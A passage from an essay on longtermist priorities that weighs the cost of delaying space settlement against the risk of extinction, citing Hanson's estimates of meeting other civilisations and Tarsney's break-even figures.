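The advice about delay would change only if galaxies were becoming unreachable far faster than they are today. Even if the rate were a thousand times higher, a one percent improvement in the chance of success would still justify waiting 50,000 years. Other civilisations could more plausibly increase the loss from delay. If Hanson and colleagues are right that our descendants would meet another civilisation 200 million to 2 billion years from now, each year of delay would lose between one part in 1.3 billion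 and one part in 130 million of our eventual territory, roughly 4 to 40 times the loss from cosmic expansion. That is still far too little to justify taking a one percent greater risk of extinction.

For deciding between safety and present needs, whether people or their machines can settle other stars at all matters much more than their exact speed. It determines whether value can keep growing after the Solar System is full and whether humanity can survive the loss of a planet or a star. On Tarsney's cautious inputs, it changes the break-even rate by a factor of about 11,000.
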